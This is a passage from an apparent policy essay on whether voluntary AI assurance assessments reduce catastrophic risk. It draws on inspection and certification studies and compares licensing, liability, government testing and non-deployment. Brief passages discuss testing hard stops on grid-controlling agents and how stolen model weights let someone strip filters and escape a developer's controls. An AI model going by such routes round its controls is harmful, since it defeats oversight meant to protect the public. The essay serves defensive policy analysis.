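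A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), avoided this weakness by examining a federal programme that chose some sites by lottery. It found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, injuries at inspected sites fell by only 4% over about four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison sites within three years. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, so even a 4% reduction is a good return.

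These studies support the general claim that inspection changes behaviour, but they provide little evidence of the size of its effect on catastrophes. Government inspectors can impose penalties, which an assessor under a voluntary standard can't. Injuries, unlike catastrophes, also happen often enough for managers to learn from them.

Researchers could not repeat the experiment with catastrophes, because they would need roughly 1,850 events in the comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction. If each utility had one three-day blackout every fifty years, each group would need 92,500 years of operation, or 1,000 utilities for about 92 years. Researchers could instead study an earlier outcome, such as whether hard stops fail in drills. Suppose the Alliance randomly chose half of 400 deployments for assessment and held surprise drills at all 400 six months later. If assessment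 cut the share of hard stops that failed from 20% to 10%, this trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Certification is a closer comparison with the Annex than government inspection is, because companies choose it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, using American data from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The study matched similar workplaces, compared their changes over time, and estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety also improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations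 were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next, which is somewhat encouraging for power grids.

The relationship was much weaker in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, but they averaged 0.59 fatal accidents, compared with 0.05. The difference in fatal accidents may depend on very few deaths, because the averages count every firm equally. Eleven deaths at eleven ten-person firms would account for almost the whole rate among certified firms. Certification was also more common in dangerous industries, and a survey of one period can't show what effect certification had.

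All three certification studies concern ordinary workplace safety, which can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. A utility could make the same mistake if it took a yearly fall in its agent's small errors as evidence of safety when nobody had tested the hard stop.

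Research on hospitals is less favourable to private assessors. According to Healthcare Dive, Harvard researchers compared 3,337 accredited American hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed instead. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. For surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* reports that the difference for medical conditions wasn't statistically significant and suggests that the two kinds of review may have become alike. The comparison suggests that a private assessor adds little where a public one already does similar work, but public assessors rarely do such work for AI. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because both groups were inspected.

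In a response to the Harvard study, Pellegrini (2019) cites 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. But a count treats weak and strong studies equally, and favourable results may be easier to publish.

A certificate can also increase risk by encouraging wider use of AI agents. On the earlier figures, an approval step cuts the expected rate of three-day blackouts from 0.02 to 0.001 a year. If the utility responds to the certificate by putting similar agents in charge of 30 regions, the expected total rises to 0.03 a year, more than the 0.02 for a single agent with no approval step. Some of this wider use is intended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, lists more confident deployment, "especially in high-stakes sectors", among the benefits of auditing.

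Whether the extra use is harmful depends on what the agents replace. The 30 agents would halve the total if human operators caused 0.002 such blackouts a year in each region, but would double it if operators caused only 0.0005. The Annex could limit the problem by letting a verdict lapse when a utility adds sites or cuts staff, as well as when the system changes. Otherwise a utility might pass the assessment and then dismiss the night staff who watch the agent.

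### Who volunteers and who carries the risk

A voluntary scheme may attract the companies that need it least. In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) describes how this can make a scheme look effective. Members of one government workplace safety programme have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Judging by the members' records, the methods will then seem to have worked.

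How much a scheme lowers risk also depends on who takes part. For example, eight careful utilities might each expect 0.001 three-day blackouts a year and two careless ones 0.02 each, for a total of 0.048. If assessment halves each participant's risk, the total falls by 8% when only the careful utilities volunteer and by 42% when only the careless ones do. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites with the most to gain.

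Security Boulevard's 2026 commentary *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk as early entrants in the STAR for AI registry. One would expect such companies to join first. Firms that sell security tools for AI agents were missing, even though their customers may rely on those tools to meet the Annex's criteria.

Customers and insurers could pressure reluctant companies. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy AI systems to require audits, and to require the developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Neither requirement would apply to a company that sells nothing to governments.

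Some of the risk also lies outside the products that customers see. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and several of the 2026 incidents began in developers' own tests. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and its protection against theft. The Annex could cover part of this risk by treating any internal agent that can reach real systems as a production system.

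Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove the filters and run the model where the developer's hard stop can't reach it. So can anyone who downloads published weights, though in that case the developer could have tested the model first and decided not to publish. Once the weights are out, the remaining protection is at the target, such as the grid's interlock or a chemical supplier's checks on its customers. Assessors can test these controls too, but the supplier may not use AI and would then have little reason to join an AI assurance programme.

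### Licensing, liability, government testing and not deploying

Under licensing, nobody may deploy, or perhaps even train, certain AI systems without an authority's permission. Its advocates want a regulator that can refuse permission before any harm occurs. Licensing doesn't rely on the riskiest companies to volunteer, because a careless company can't legally stay outside the system. But licensing still needs tests that predict real performance. PIP was required to have a certificate to sell its implants, and that requirement did not expose its fraud. A regulator would also have to decide quickly whether each model update needs a new licence.

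Advocates of liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that no catalogue lists. This approach doesn't assume that someone can identify the important controls in advance or that outsiders can test them. The main difficulty is that a catastrophe can cost more than the company owns. The breast implant maker PIP went into liquidation on 30 March 2010, two weeks after the inspection that exposed it. Its victims turned to the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whose liability France's highest court confirmed only in 2023. Some lawyers therefore favour heavy extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, since a company can still pay for those.

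Compulsory insurance would make companies pay in advance. But an insurer without data on past catastrophes would probably base its prices on an assessment of the controls, so it would depend on the same tests. Liability may be more useful when it applies to the assessors. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that French rulings in 2024 again held that PIP's certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced or evidence-based inspections. Similar liability would give AI assessors a good reason to compare the logs.

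Government testing has the best record in the evidence above, since public inspectors reduced injuries in California and exposed PIP. Officials can choose the test date, use classified knowledge about weapons, and test a model before release. If the law compels companies to take part, the case for government testing doesn't have to assume that the right ones will volunteer. The premise that assessment changes behaviour is also more plausible, because a government can impose penalties. But the case still assumes that tests predict performance under stress, and government testers can make mistakes, as the AISI incident showed. Without legal powers, they also depend on the companies for access.

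Not deploying a system requires the fewest assumptions. If the grid agent has no access to breakers, nobody has to identify, test or trust the controls on how it uses them. But the utility loses whatever the agent would have done better than its staff, including preventing some blackouts. A compromise is to let the agent recommend switching operations and have operators carry them out, although operators who accept every recommendation would provide little protection.

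One utility's restraint doesn't stop other utilities from using the model, and the developer still has it. Some advocates therefore want a wider halt to the development of the most capable models, which would also prevent harm from developers' internal use and from models not yet trained. A halt would work only if every developer able to build such models complied. Someone would have to verify compliance, probably by inspecting data centres, and would face the same problems of access and concealment as any other assessor.
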